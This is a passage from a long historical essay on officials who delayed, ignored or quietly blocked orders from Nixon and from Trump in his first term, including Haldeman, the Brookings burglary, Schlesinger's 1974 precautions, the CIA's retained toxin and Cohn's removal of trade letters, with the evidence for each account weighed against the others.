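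The committee could therefore show that the efficiency argument was largely wrong without proving what any particular officer felt. MacGregor accepts that Royall sincerely cared about Black soldiers' welfare, in a paternalistic way, but also believes that talk of efficiency helped other officers rationalise prejudice and habit. Officials' responses to contrary evidence are more revealing. Gray and Collins changed their minds about assignments, but the Chamberlin Board, a panel of senior officers appointed by Gray to review the policy, did not support change. After spending four months consulting more than 60 Army officials and some 280 officers and men, it recommended keeping both segregation and the quota, arguing that the matter was best left to experienced combat leaders, who almost all opposed integration. Gray and Collins did not act on its advice. When the staff decided to reconvene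 the board to consider the lessons of Korea, Black soldiers were already fighting in the 9th Infantry's white battalions.

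## Richard Nixon's staff and the orders they let wait

Richard Nixon had served eight years as Eisenhower's vice president and knew that a president's orders could have little effect. While planning his own White House in December 1968, he turned to H. R. Haldeman, a former advertising executive who had managed his campaign. According to HistoryNet, Haldeman's job as chief of staff was to keep the cabinet in line and make sure it carried out the president's agenda. Haldeman also took it on himself to decide which of the president's orders nobody should carry out.

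Historians can check some of what Nixon's aides later said about delaying his orders, because a hidden system began recording his conversations in early 1971. For earlier orders, they have to rely on documents and the memories of the men involved, several of whom went to prison.

### How Haldeman held orders back

Haldeman often ignored orders from Nixon that he considered "petty, vindictive", according to Time's report on *The Ends of Power* (1978), the memoir he wrote with Joseph DiMona. One was to give lie-detector tests to State Department employees en masse to find out who was leaking secrets. According to Black's biography *Richard M. Nixon* (2007), Haldeman also generally ignored orders to fire trusted associates and to cut off contact with large numbers of journalists. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recalled in Time's *Watergate* his impression that many of Nixon's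 heated instructions never got further than the yellow pads on which Haldeman wrote them down.

No dates are given for these orders, so it is hard to check how long any of them was delayed or what Nixon said when he found out. Larry Higby, who had followed Haldeman from the advertising agency to the White House, gives the fullest description of what happened next. He told HistoryNet that Nixon and Haldeman had an understanding that Haldeman would not do things he felt were really wrong. Haldeman let the president cool off, then went back "a day or two later", said he had not carried out the order, and explained why.

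If Higby is right, Haldeman's stalling was covert for a day or two at most. Nixon did not know which orders Haldeman was holding, but he knew that Haldeman held some, and he found out about each one in time to insist on it. The practice also differs from pause-and-confirm, because Haldeman told Nixon about the delay afterward and took Nixon's silence in the meantime as permission to wait. Still, Haldeman brought each order back to Nixon and gave his reasons. Petronius did this only in Josephus's version of the story, at the risk of his life.

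Higby was a loyal former aide speaking decades later. Haldeman also had reason to remember himself as a restraint on Nixon, because he published his memoir while serving a sentence for perjury in the Watergate cover-up. Time judged the book badly flawed and too self-protective, and reported that he had reconstructed how one erased conversation "might have gone". In *Ehrlichman Reviews Haldeman*, John Ehrlichman, Nixon's chief domestic adviser, joked about the book's imagined quotations.

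Haldeman did regret not having confronted Nixon's worse impulses "frontally", though he noted that two men who had done so, the cabinet secretary Robert Finch and the communications director Herbert Klein, quickly lost influence. Quiet delay had let Haldeman stay close to the president and continue delaying his orders.

Nixon also gave orders that his subordinates thought rash. John Dean, the White House counsel, told the Senate's Watergate committee that he had restrained "many wild and crazy schemes", according to Time's *The Hearings*. When Haldeman demanded that someone follow Senator Edward Kennedy around the clock, Dean got the project cancelled by arguing that people might mistake the tracker for a threat to Kennedy's life. After a Cabinet meeting about leaks on 29 June 1971, Haldeman told four aides, including Dean, Higby and White House personnel chief Fred Malek, to work out how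 to deal with leaks. Dean testified that he and Malek never took this seriously, while Higby and the fourth aide kept pushing, according to WPA Film Library's *Watergate Hearings, June 25, 1973*. As far as Dean knew, the project never identified a leaker.

### Hoover and the Huston Plan

In the summer of 1970, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover stopped one of Nixon's plans by objecting to it. Salon's *You could blackmail LBJ* (2014), an extract from the historian Ken Hughes's book *Chasing Shadows*, describes a secret plan by the White House aide Tom Charles Huston to expand break-ins, wiretaps and mail opening in the name of fighting domestic terrorism. Nixon approved the plan in July. Hoover objected through the attorney general, John Mitchell, and Nixon revoked his approval before the end of the month.

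Hoover's reasons were mixed. He had called opening mail illegal, which it was, but he also warned that the press might find out, and he did not object to other agencies seeking the attorney general's permission for their own wiretaps. The FBI had carried out burglaries under his direction for decades before he stopped them in 1966. According to Haldeman's memoir, Hoover had told Nixon's circle in 1968 how much political wiretapping Lyndon Johnson had done as president, and Nixon was convinced that Hoover was refusing him illegal favours he had done for earlier presidents.

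This suggests that Hoover was mainly guarding his agency. If he had been guarding the law, he would have objected long before 1970, and he would have minded other agencies breaking it too. His position protected the FBI from blame if the plan became public. It also kept a large programme of illegal searches from starting on a president's written authority, so Americans whose letters and homes were at stake benefited whatever his motive. But they could not rely on his caution, since he had made the opposite choice under other presidents.

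The objection also did not change what Nixon wanted. He dropped the plan because the man whose agents would have done much of the work opposed it, but less than a year later he told Haldeman to carry it out.

The White House had already bypassed Hoover once. Dean testified that in late 1969 or early 1970 Ehrlichman wanted a wiretap on a newsman, whom Dean believed to be the columnist Joseph Kraft. Hoover was unwilling, so Ehrlichman gave the job to Jack Caulfield, a former New York detective on the White House staff. Caulfield told Dean that he had held the ladder in a Georgetown alley and kept watch while a colleague worked at the top. This is Dean's memory of Caulfield's story, but it fits Haldeman's explanation for the secret agents. According to a sceptical discussion in the New York Review of Books, Haldeman said Nixon resorted to them because the bureaucracy resisted his orders to tap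 telephones and plug leaks.

### The order to burgle Brookings

On 13 June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War leaked by Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon aide. Four days later Nixon met his closest advisers in the Oval Office. Haldeman told him that he could blackmail Johnson with a file on the halt in bombing North Vietnam, which Johnson had announced less than a week before the 1968 election. Haldeman added that Huston swore there was a copy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Nixon told Haldeman to carry out Huston's plan "on a thievery basis" and to "Blow the safe and get it", according to the transcript in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition.

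Haldeman, who supposedly restrained Nixon, had brought up both the file and the blackmail. Hughes writes that Haldeman had a milder method in mind, in which officials would visit Brookings on the pretext of inspecting how it stored classified papers and then confiscate the file. Kissinger asked what good the file would do. Hughes adds that nobody in the room pointed out that the burglary would be illegal.

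Nixon gave the order again on 30 June, telling Haldeman to "just break in and take it out", according to the tape quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Guardians of the Nixon Flame*. In HistoryNet's condensed version of the conversation, Haldeman replied that he had no problem with breaking in and suggested inspecting the safe.

At 8:45 the next morning in the Oval Office, Nixon pounded his desk and asked Haldeman whether they had raided Brookings overnight. Haldeman said, "No, sir, they didn't," and Nixon shouted at him to get it done, according to the transcript in the Miller Center's *I Want the Brookings Institute Safe Cleaned Out* (2023). On 2 July Nixon raised it again, saying he had really meant it and wanted somebody to "go in and crack that safe", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times (1999).

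Nothing happened for two weeks, which fits Haldeman's habit of leaving such orders on the yellow pad. The 1 July exchange fits Higby's account less well. In it, Haldeman admitted that the raid had not taken place, but only when Nixon asked, and he gave no reason and raised no objection.

The order doesn't look rash, either. Nixon gave it four times in sixteen days, angrily each time. Hughes thinks Nixon feared that the file showed his own secret efforts in 1968 to thwart the Vietnam peace talks, and argues that poor impulse control had nothing to do with the order. Ehrlichman gave a tamer explanation on television in the 1990s, saying that Nixon wanted to recover stolen sets of the Pentagon Papers. On either account, Nixon had a settled reason for wanting the safe opened, so waiting for him to calm down would not have worked.

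### How the burglary was called off

While Nixon was pressing Haldeman, the order was also moving through Charles Colson, an aide who met the president privately. Dean testified that Caulfield came to him in alarm in late June or early July. Colson, acting on Ehrlichman's direction, had told Caulfield to burgle Brookings for leaked documents. A colleague of Caulfield's had inspected the building, made friends with a guard, and found the security very tight. Caulfield reported this to Colson. Practical objections like this often stop an order, but Colson responded with a more dangerous one, telling Caulfield to keep going and, if necessary, to plant a firebomb and take the papers during the commotion.

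Dean told Caulfield to do nothing further and took a military flight to California, where Nixon and his staff had gone. He told Ehrlichman that the scheme was insane. Ehrlichman said okay, telephoned Colson, and called it off. In a 2014 talk at the Commonwealth Club, Dean recalled that Ehrlichman hung up and asked, "Anything else, counselor?" Dean also said that before leaving he had checked the District of Columbia's legal code and found that a death in the fire would make it a capital crime.

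Parts of Dean's story are well supported. He told it under oath in June 1973, three weeks before the public learned that Nixon had taped himself, and the tapes later confirmed that the president wanted a burglary at Brookings. The Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Said to Reveal Nixon Break-In Order* found no evidence that one took place. The only evidence for the firebomb is what Caulfield told Dean, and a Colson associate later said the suggestion had been a joke. In one newspaper report of a later talk, the Los Angeles Times' *'Insanity' in Nixon's White House*, Dean hears of the firebomb from Ehrlichman by telephone, so either Dean or the reporter had confused the story by then. HistoryNet credits Haldeman with shelving the plan. Haldeman may well have let it wait in June, but Dean, who was there, says Ehrlichman made the call that ended it.

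In Dean's account, the Brookings order lapsed. He did not describe anyone going back to Nixon about it, though Ehrlichman may have told him privately. Nixon had given the order four times, but a junior colleague persuaded Ehrlichman, one of the president's senior aides, to drop it. Ehrlichman was also protecting himself and the White House, since an arson case would have led back to Colson and then to him. As with Hoover, self-protection and obedience to the law both gave him reason not to carry out the order.

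### Counting Jews at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 2 July 1971, the day Nixon last demanded the Brookings safe, he read that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had played down a fall in unemployment from 6.2 to 5.6 percent as a statistical quirk. According to Hughes, the Bureau's explanation was routine. Colson told Nixon he would find out which official was responsible, and had aides call the Bureau posing as *Time* reporters. The aides named Harold Goldstein, an assistant commissioner.

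The next day Nixon asked Colson whether the Bureau's staff were all Jews, and Colson said yes, with a couple of exceptions. Nixon then told Haldeman that most Jews were disloyal and that he wanted a look at any sensitive area of government where Jews worked. He mentioned that Malek was not Jewish. Haldeman answered "I sure do" when Nixon asked whether he understood, and agreed that Jewish officials were against the administration, according to a transcript in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition. No known record shows Haldeman going back to Nixon a day or two later with reasons for not doing this.

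Documents published by Slate show that Nixon's staff acted on the order quickly. On 24 July Nixon asked how many of the Bureau's senior staff were Jews, and Haldeman said an aide was already getting the answer. On 26 July Haldeman sent Malek a memo asking about the "demographic breakdown" of the Bureau's key people. Malek replied the next day that 13 of the 35 officials whose party he had been able to check "fit the other demographic criterion". He had worked this out from their surnames.

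Malek remembered a longer resistance. Slate's *Malek Talks!* (2011) quotes at length from his oral history for the Nixon Library, in which he said that the request had seemed strange and he did not know how to answer it. He said that after the fifth request, Haldeman told him to give the president something "so we can check this off and move on". There may well have been earlier requests, since someone was working on the count before 24 July. But if Malek was slow-walking the order, Haldeman was the one pressing him to carry it out. Haldeman's remark about checking it off could mean that he thought a meaningless number would satisfy Nixon and end the matter, but the matter continued.

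On 8 September Malek wrote that he had met several times with Labor Secretary James Hodgson to convince him of "the need for fairly drastic moves". The Bureau would transfer Goldstein to a routine post and move two other officials with Jewish-sounding names. The new structure would take the most critical areas away from a deputy commissioner whose name also sounded Jewish. Malek added that he would have liked the changes to go further. Goldstein lost some of his main duties, got a new supervisor, and retired less than a year later at 57.

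When reporters found the July memo in 1988, Malek told them he had taken no part in moving anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GOP Official Drew Up List on Jews* (1988). The September memo, which they had not seen, shows that he had. His oral history makes the episode sound harmless, because the administration replaced the Bureau's commissioner, who was not Jewish, with one who was. But the old commissioner stayed until January 1973, more than a year after Malek planned the transfers, according to an editors' note in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition.

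Malek's story is the clearest warning against taking an official's own account of his delay at face value. He told friends, reporters and Jewish leaders that he had ignored several demands before giving in. This may be true, but the delay protected nobody at the Bureau. He did not tell Nixon that the count was wrong, and after producing it he helped remove people on the list. The order was also easier to carry out than the Brookings burglary, which practical obstacles had slowed. Counting people by surname required no money, burglar or outside agency, and one member of Malek's staff could do it at a desk.

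### Choosing who receives the order

At a staff meeting on 19 December 1968, before he started the job, Haldeman warned the new administration against "end-running", meaning going privately to the president for a decision nobody else had checked. He told his staff that nothing should reach Nixon until competent people had reviewed it. The system was good at stopping officials who tried to get round Haldeman, but it could not stop Nixon from doing so himself.

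In the 1 July conversation where he learned that nobody had raided Brookings, Nixon also told Haldeman to find him a man by half past twelve "to work directly with me". He said he wanted somebody as tough as he was, not a high-minded lawyer like Ehrlichman or Dean. If Dean is right, he and Ehrlichman called the burglary off within days.

Colson already filled much of the role. He became the president's usual choice for dubious or plainly illegal commands, according to HistoryNet, and Haldeman wrote that he had won Nixon's confidence by deliberately appealing to his vindictive side. Haldeman blamed this combination for the Watergate scandal. Colson called the theory perhaps the biggest hoax since Clifford Irving's forged autobiography of Howard Hughes. The New York Review of Books reviewer also doubted that Colson explained so much. The White House had secretly investigated Edward Kennedy's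 car accident at Chappaquiddick before Colson had any power there, and the reviewer thought Nixon must have learned from Haldeman that Caulfield was available for such work. Haldeman had an obvious interest in blaming a route that bypassed him for things that had partly gone through him.

The pattern on the tapes weakens the idea of a chief of staff as a safeguard. Haldeman could hold up only the orders Nixon gave him, and a president will take the orders he cares about most, or is most ashamed of, to someone more willing. The order for lie-detector tests at the State Department could go no further than a yellow pad because Nixon did not care enough to ask Colson to arrange them. He did care about Brookings, and within weeks Colson had a detective inspecting the building. This kind of delay will therefore look more effective in an aide's memoirs than it was, because the aide remembers the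 orders he stopped and may never have seen the ones that went elsewhere.

Haldeman's honesty probably made this worse. When he told Nixon he had not carried out an order, Nixon could reconsider it, but he also learned whom not to ask next time. Hoover's objection in 1970 had the same effects. An official who stalls secretly can hide this for a while, but only by deceiving the leader. Open objection and disclosed delay both work only if the leader accepts being told no, at least sometimes.

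Some checks remained despite the bypasses, because Colson still needed someone to do the job. Caulfield had spent his career as a detective and was not easily shocked, yet he went to Dean. Dean had no authority over Colson, so he went to Ehrlichman, who did. By luck, Caulfield worked for Dean and Ehrlichman was in a mood to listen.

The White House then found people who were less likely to balk. Ehrlichman set up the Special Investigations Unit, known as the Plumbers because one of its jobs was to stop leaks. Hughes counts the Brookings order among Nixon's reasons for creating it. The unit recruited Gordon Liddy, a former FBI agent, and Howard Hunt, a former CIA agent with experience of covert operations. In September 1971 their team broke into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. On 17 June 1972, exactly a year after Nixon first ordered the Brookings burglary, police arrested five men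 who had broken into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building. Liddy and Hunt had planned the break-in. No evidence shows that Nixon or Haldeman specifically approved it, but the cover-up that followed sent Haldeman to prison and ended Nixon's presidency.

Dean said he learned of the break-in at the psychiatrist's office only later, and that his colleagues had kept him out of the Plumbers because he knew about the plan for Brookings.

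## Nixon's military and intelligence orders

Haldeman's yellow pads recorded orders about journalists and personnel. Nixon's orders about bombs and poisons went to the Pentagon and the CIA, where officials reportedly held some back too. The stakes were higher in these cases, but the evidence for most of them is weaker. In the table, a *document* is a record made at the time, *participant's testimony* is what a person involved said later, and *hearsay* is what someone learned from others.

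| Episode | Evidence that Nixon gave the order | Evidence that officials held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing Damascus airport, 1969 | Participant's testimony | Participant's testimony |
| Nuclear strike on North Korea, 1969 | Hearsay | Hearsay |
| Unusual military orders, 1974 | None; officials feared an order he might give | Participant's testimony about a precaution |
| Destroying toxin stocks, 1970 | Document | Document and sworn testimony |

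### Bombing Damascus airport

On 29 August 1969, two members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked a TWA airliner because they wrongly believed that Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington, was on board. They made the pilots land in Damascus, got everyone off and blew up the aircraft's nose, according to ADST's *The PFLP Hijacking of TWA 840* (2015), from an archive of American diplomats' recollections.

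Kissinger described Nixon's reaction to the hijacking in his 2022 book *Leadership*. Nixon was with friends when Kissinger told him the news, and he told Kissinger to bomb the airport. Kissinger and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird moved warships closer but ordered no attack. The next morning Nixon asked whether anything else had happened, seemed satisfied to hear that nothing had, and did not mention bombing the airport again.

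Later accounts add that Laird told the White House the weather ruled out a strike. Late August in Damascus is almost always dry and clear, so his excuse, like Petronius's about the harvest, would have worked only on a leader who did not want to check it.

The documents confirm the hijacking and the diplomacy that followed. Syria had broken off relations with the United States in 1967, so the State Department worked through Italy, which represented American interests there, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the episode. Syria released most of the passengers but held six Israelis. William Rogers reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* that only two were still there, that the crisis atmosphere had eased, and that getting them out would probably take a long time. These documents don't prove that Nixon had ordered an attack. That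 claim comes from the men who say they stopped it, and Kissinger published his account more than fifty years later.

If Kissinger's account is right, this is the best example in Nixon's presidency of a night's delay stopping a rash order. The hijacked plane had just landed in Damascus with Americans aboard, including the diplomat Thomas Boyatt, who was looking after his fellow passengers. By morning, Nixon could have learned that a raid might kill them. Kissinger told him that nothing had happened, which left Nixon free to insist or to let the matter go. But Kissinger does not describe telling Nixon that he and Laird had overruled him. We can't tell whether Nixon had changed his mind or barely remembered the order.

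### The drunken order to attack North Korea

The other 1969 story is better known but harder to believe. On 15 April a North Korean fighter shot down an EC-121, a US Navy reconnaissance aircraft, over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 people on board. George Carver, the CIA's leading Vietnam specialist, reportedly said that Nixon became furious and ordered a tactical nuclear strike. In this account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were asked to recommend targets, but Kissinger telephoned them and they agreed to do nothing "until Nixon sobered up in the morning".

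Snopes' *Did Richard Nixon order Nuclear Strike On North Korea While Drunk?* traces this claim to Anthony Summers and Robbyn Swan's *The Arrogance of Power*, a biography published in 2000, six years after Carver died. Snopes found no other evidence for the claim and declined to rate it true or false. In the quotation, Carver does not say that he heard Nixon's order or Kissinger's call, and as a Vietnam specialist he had no obvious reason to be on the line. Nixon did drink, and according to a transcript of an October 1973 telephone call, Kissinger told his deputy Brent Scowcroft that the president had been "loaded" when Kissinger spoke to him. But that was four years later, and Kissinger and Scowcroft were putting off a call from the British prime minister.

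A pilot's recollection gives Carver's story some indirect support. Bruce Charles told reporters that within hours of the shootdown, a colonel ordered him to get ready to attack a North Korean airstrip. His F-4 fighter carried a B61 nuclear bomb, more than 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to Newser's *Nixon Considered Nuking N. Korea*. After several hours of waiting, Charles was told to stand down. Truthdig's *Nixon Thought About Nuking North Korea* concluded that Nixon appeared to have ordered the preparations and quickly changed his mind. Charles could describe the alert, but not who had ordered it or why. Commanders can put aircraft on alert in a crisis without a presidential order to attack, so his account doesn't confirm Carver's story.

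The declassified papers show that American officials considered nuclear weapons, though not in the way Carver described. One plan, code-named Freedom Drop, covered nuclear attacks on as many as 16 North Korean targets. According to Newser, the military presented Nixon with a nuclear option two months after the shootdown. Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine, discusses Carver's claim alongside these later documents, but a plan the military drew up in June doesn't show that Nixon gave an order in April.

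The record of that week shows several days of sober argument. Nixon wanted to hit back, and his advisers weighed bombing a North Korean airfield with conventional weapons against resuming reconnaissance flights under armed escort. Laird and Rogers opposed a strike, while Kissinger leaned towards one. On 18 April Nixon announced that the flights would continue with protection. The United States never retaliated, which is still a source of anger on the veterans' website Talking Proud. Kissinger later judged the American response weak. Given his position that week, it is odd that he is the one restraining Nixon in Carver's story.

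The same crisis produced a real but little-remembered delay, though Nixon eventually got his way. Laird had halted the reconnaissance flights after the shootdown. In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Kissinger complained that the Pentagon did not restart them until 8 May, almost three weeks after Nixon had publicly said they would continue.

Popular retellings have merged the two 1969 stories. *Pres Nixon a nuclear war a week*, an unsourced post on an alternate-history forum, claims that Kissinger and his associates had a policy of waiting 24 hours before carrying out any order Nixon gave while drunk. The evidence supports at most one such night, when the order concerned Damascus, and does not show a policy.

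### Schlesinger's instruction in 1974

James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, was preparing for orders Nixon had not given. In the spring of 1974 Joseph Laitin, who had handled public affairs in Johnson's White House, asked Schlesinger whether a president could use nuclear weapons without the defense secretary knowing, and whose orders the troops would obey if Nixon refused to leave office. Nixon had reportedly alarmed people by saying that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead.

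Schlesinger's own account is fairly modest. Taylor, writing for Warfare History Network, quotes him as saying that in July 1974 he told General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that every order from the White House "had to come to me directly, immediately upon receipt", and that there were to be no extraordinary measures. Taylor says that Brown confirmed this, but the words he quotes from Brown describe normal procedure, under which orders to troops had to pass through a high-level command centre at the Pentagon. They show that the White House would have found it hard to bypass Schlesinger, but not that he had set up anything new.

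The journalist Seymour Hersh gave a fuller version in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1983. According to UPI's *Schlesinger worried Nixon might call out Marines* (1983), Hersh wrote that Schlesinger asked Brown to promise that none of the chiefs would act on a White House order to use force without immediately telling Schlesinger. One of the chiefs told Hersh that when Brown passed this on, they "sat around looking at" their fingernails, and that if they agreed on anything, it was that Schlesinger was "coming unglued".

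Schlesinger also checked which troops Nixon could call on. The Marines had the strongest force near Washington, and he distrusted their commandant, General Robert Cushman, who as deputy director of the CIA had approved agency help for men in the Plumbers' circle. So Schlesinger found out how quickly the Army could bring the 82nd Airborne Division from North Carolina. Cushman laughed and said "Oh God" when a reporter read him the story.

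The *New York Times* first made the precautions public in a front-page report on 25 August 1974, about two weeks after Nixon resigned. According to a *Time* article about the anonymous "resistance" official of the Trump years, the *Times* relied on a senior Pentagon official who called the danger "hypothetical". The report also quoted Schlesinger as saying he had been careful not to interfere with the lawful chain of command.

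Later writers made the instruction sound much stronger. A profile of Schlesinger in Time says he ordered the military to disregard White House orders unless he or Kissinger had cleared them. A general who only has to inform the secretary can do so while carrying out the order, but a rule requiring clearance lets the secretary stop the order by doing nothing. Schlesinger's own words can be read either way, since an order that must "come to" him might go no further. Hersh's version falls between the two, because the chiefs were to inform Schlesinger before they acted.

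The difference also matters legally. The chain of command ran from the president through the secretary of defense to the commanders in the field, so Schlesinger was entitled to see military orders, but he had no right to veto lawful ones. Only the president could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Kissinger was secretary of state and national security adviser, and neither post gave him a place in the chain. The stronger version would therefore have required officers to disobey lawful orders at the direction of two men who had no authority to block those orders.

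The historian Stanley Kutler thought the story was untrue. In History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, he argued that it came from Schlesinger alone and that no document supported it. Brown had sent commanders a message on 8 August urging greater vigilance, and Schlesinger sent two more the next day, as Gerald Ford took over. Kutler considered Schlesinger's messages boilerplate. General Bruce Palmer, who received them as head of the Readiness Command, told Kutler in 1987 that the message was "insulting to our uniformed men and women". Kutler added that by the first week of August Nixon was a broken man who had accepted that he would have to resign.

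Kutler is right that there is no document, and nobody has shown that Nixon considered using troops to stay in power. But he goes too far in treating Schlesinger as the only source, because the chief who spoke to Hersh remembered Brown passing on the request. That chief was anonymous and speaking nine years later, but he is a useful witness because he thought Schlesinger was losing his grip and had no reason to flatter him. The August messages are also weak evidence against a July conversation. Some journalists have argued that Schlesinger would have been foolish to put such an instruction in writing. The Pentagon's own OSD Historical Office accepts that he kept Nixon from giving improper orders in his final days, though Nixon may never have meant to give any.

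The instruction probably could not have achieved much. It depended on the chiefs, who were embarrassed by it and would have had only minutes to act on a nuclear order. It was also hidden from Nixon, so he could not reconsider or overrule it. The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* praises Schlesinger for a "loyal act of disloyalty", but this assumes that he had judged the danger correctly, which was never tested because Nixon left office.

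The story still influenced later officials. The Japan Times (2021) reports that, according to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, knew in the last days of Trump's first term that he was "pulling a Schlesinger". He told senior officers to consult him before acting on any order to attack, including a nuclear one, and had each agree aloud. Milley had less authority to do this than Schlesinger, because the chairman advises the president and does not command forces.

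### The toxin that the CIA kept

Nixon's order to destroy toxins is the best documented of the four, and the only one meant to get rid of weapons. In November 1969, after a months-long review, he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. On 14 February 1970 he extended this to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Army held the stocks at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the CIA had been paying for secret work on poisons since 1952.

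In 1975 the Church Committee, a Senate panel investigating the intelligence agencies, found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. The toxin had been in a vault in a little-used CIA laboratory in Washington for five years. Shellfish toxin kills in tiny amounts, and the agency had used it in suicide devices for its own people. Francis Gary Powers was carrying one when the Soviet Union shot down his U-2 spy plane in 1960.

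In February 1970, Nathan Gordon, a CIA chemist, drafted a memo for a senior official, Thomas Karamessines, to send to Richard Helms, the agency's director. Gordon pointed out that Nixon's orders would lead the Army to destroy the material at Fort Detrick, and suggested moving the CIA's share to a private laboratory in Baltimore if Helms wanted to keep it. The memo was unsigned. Its attached list included about five grams of shellfish toxin, roughly half the amount later found in the vault.

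If Helms had approved the memo, he would have been defying the president. He testified that he had told his subordinates to get rid of the toxin and assumed that they had. No written order from him survives. Gordon testified that he had never received such an instruction. He said he had kept the toxin because he understood Nixon's orders to apply to the Defense Department, and because it was costly to make and might be useful for research. Both men were under oath, and both had reason to protect themselves. The documents and the toxin prove that the CIA did not carry out Nixon's order, but they do not show who made that decision.

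If Gordon thought the order did not cover the CIA, he was misreading it rather than slow-walking it. But his draft treated keeping the toxin as a decision that needed the director's approval, which makes it harder to believe he thought so. Neither Gordon nor anyone above him asked the White House, which could have settled the question in a day.

### Delaying an attack and delaying disarmament

Much the same argument supported delaying both the air raid on Damascus and the destruction of the toxin. An air raid cannot be undone, so waiting keeps the president's options open. Destroying a toxin that is slow and expensive to make is also hard to undo, and Gordon could reasonably tell himself that it could always be destroyed later. An official who prefers reversible choices will delay both orders, even though the raid would have killed people and destroying the toxin would have removed a means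 of killing them.

By Kissinger's account, Nixon gave the Damascus order on the spur of the moment and had dropped it by morning. But he made his decision on biological weapons after months of study and never reversed it. He had five years to change his mind, but nobody in the CIA raised the question with him, and he left office without learning that the agency had not carried out his order. Keeping the toxin also risked breaking an international commitment. In 1972 the United States signed a treaty banning stocks of biological and toxin weapons, and the toxin was still in the vault when the treaty took effect in March 1975.

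A failure to disarm was also much easier to hide than a failure to bomb. Nixon could learn from a newspaper that nobody had bombed Damascus, so Kissinger and Laird could not have concealed their delay for long. But somebody had to open the vault to find out whether the CIA had destroyed a few grams of poison. This did not happen until 1975, when the agency reviewed its old work at Fort Detrick. By then Helms, who said he had assumed the poison had been destroyed, was no longer director.

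## Trump's first-term aides: the trade letters and the Mueller investigation

Donald Trump learned what his aides were saying about delaying his orders while he was still president. In September 2018, Bob Woodward published *Fear*, a book about the Trump White House based on hundreds of hours of recorded interviews with mostly anonymous sources. In April 2019, the Justice Department released the report of Robert Mueller, the special counsel who had investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election and Trump's attempts to influence that investigation. Mueller named his witnesses, who could go to prison for lying to his investigators.

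### Taking letters off the desk

One of Trump's first acts as president was to pull out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact with eleven other countries, and nobody delayed it. He also wanted to leave NAFTA, the agreement with Canada and Mexico, and KORUS, the one with South Korea. He could start withdrawing from either by signing a letter that gave 180 days' notice.

About three months into his term, Trump told his staff that he wanted to announce the withdrawal from NAFTA on his hundredth day in office, according to Bloomberg's *Woodward Writes Trump Trade Plans Tempered by Cohn and Mnuchin*. He confronted Rob Porter, the staff secretary, who controlled most of the policy papers that reached him. "It's tap, tap, tap," Trump said. "You're just tapping me along." Porter drafted the withdrawal letter as instructed, but he feared it would set off an economic crisis and consulted Gary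 Cohn, Trump's chief economic adviser. Cohn told him, "I can stop this. I'll just take the paper off his desk." Both quotations come from The Hill's *Woodward*, which reports on an advance copy of Bob Woodward's book that the *Washington Post* had obtained.

Cohn also took a letter, dated 5 September 2017, that would have ended KORUS, the US trade agreement with South Korea. He told an associate that he had stolen it to protect the country and that Trump had not noticed it was gone. According to CNN, White House aides feared that the letter would endanger a top-secret American programme that could detect a North Korean missile launch within seven seconds.

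Porter said that slow-walking "happened 10 times more frequently than taking papers from his desk", according to the New Zealand Herald. This is the closest anyone in that White House has come to measuring the practice, but it is a guess, and it covers several different things. Porter counted not taking papers to Trump at all, which is covert stalling, but also telling Trump that an order needed vetting or clearance from the lawyers, which he said was "not just as an excuse". Making sure that lawyers had read an order was part of a staff secretary's job. We therefore can't tell from Porter's figure how often he was deceiving the president and how often he was doing his job.

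### What the reproduced letter proves

Trump told the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, that the story was made up and that nobody had taken anything from him. His press secretary, Sarah Sanders, called the book "nothing more than fabricated stories, many by former disgruntled employees", according to Bloomberg's *Cohn Lifted Papers Off Trump’s Desk to Stop Nafta Exit, Book Says*. But Woodward had printed a copy of the KORUS letter, which the White House did not immediately call a fake, and Cohn said nothing.

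The letter is good evidence that somebody in the administration had prepared a withdrawal from KORUS for Trump and his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, to sign. It also makes it hard to believe that Woodward's sources invented the whole episode. But the copy is unsigned, so it doesn't show that the letter was ever on Trump's desk, that he would have signed it, or that Cohn removed it. The only evidence of the theft is Cohn's boast to an associate, as told to Woodward. Many people in and around the administration believed that Cohn was one of Woodward's main sources. If so, the book's flattering account of what Cohn did came at least partly from him.

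No document supports Woodward's story about an order to kill Syria's president. According to Woodward, after a chemical attack on Syrian civilians in April 2017, Trump telephoned his defense secretary, James Mattis, and told him to have Bashar al-Assad killed. In his account, Mattis agreed to do it right away but then told an aide that they would not, and officials drew up the air strike that Trump eventually ordered. Mattis dismissed the book as fiction. Nikki Haley, the ambassador to the United Nations, said she had been part of conversations about the chemical attacks and had never heard Trump talk about assassinating Assad.

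### Mnuchin and the tax bill

Stealing the KORUS letter could not have settled the matter, because there were several versions of it. Trump kept returning to the subject, and at one meeting he said he was tired of the arguments and that the United States was getting out. He dictated a draft to his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and Porter insisted on having it rewritten so it would not embarrass them. After another debate, Trump asked to see the next version. Porter and Cohn did not produce one, and the issue did not come up again for a while.

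Trump's advisers were also arguing with him openly. In the spring Porter brought in the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, who showed Trump a map of the states that would suffer most if he left NAFTA, including swing states and others where much of his support lay. Trump decided not to send the notice and to talk tougher instead. In August he told his staff he was leaving NAFTA, KORUS and the World Trade Organization all at once. Porter and Cohn fetched the chief of staff, John Kelly, and then Mattis and the secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, who described the damage to national security and the economy. Trump backed down for a few days.

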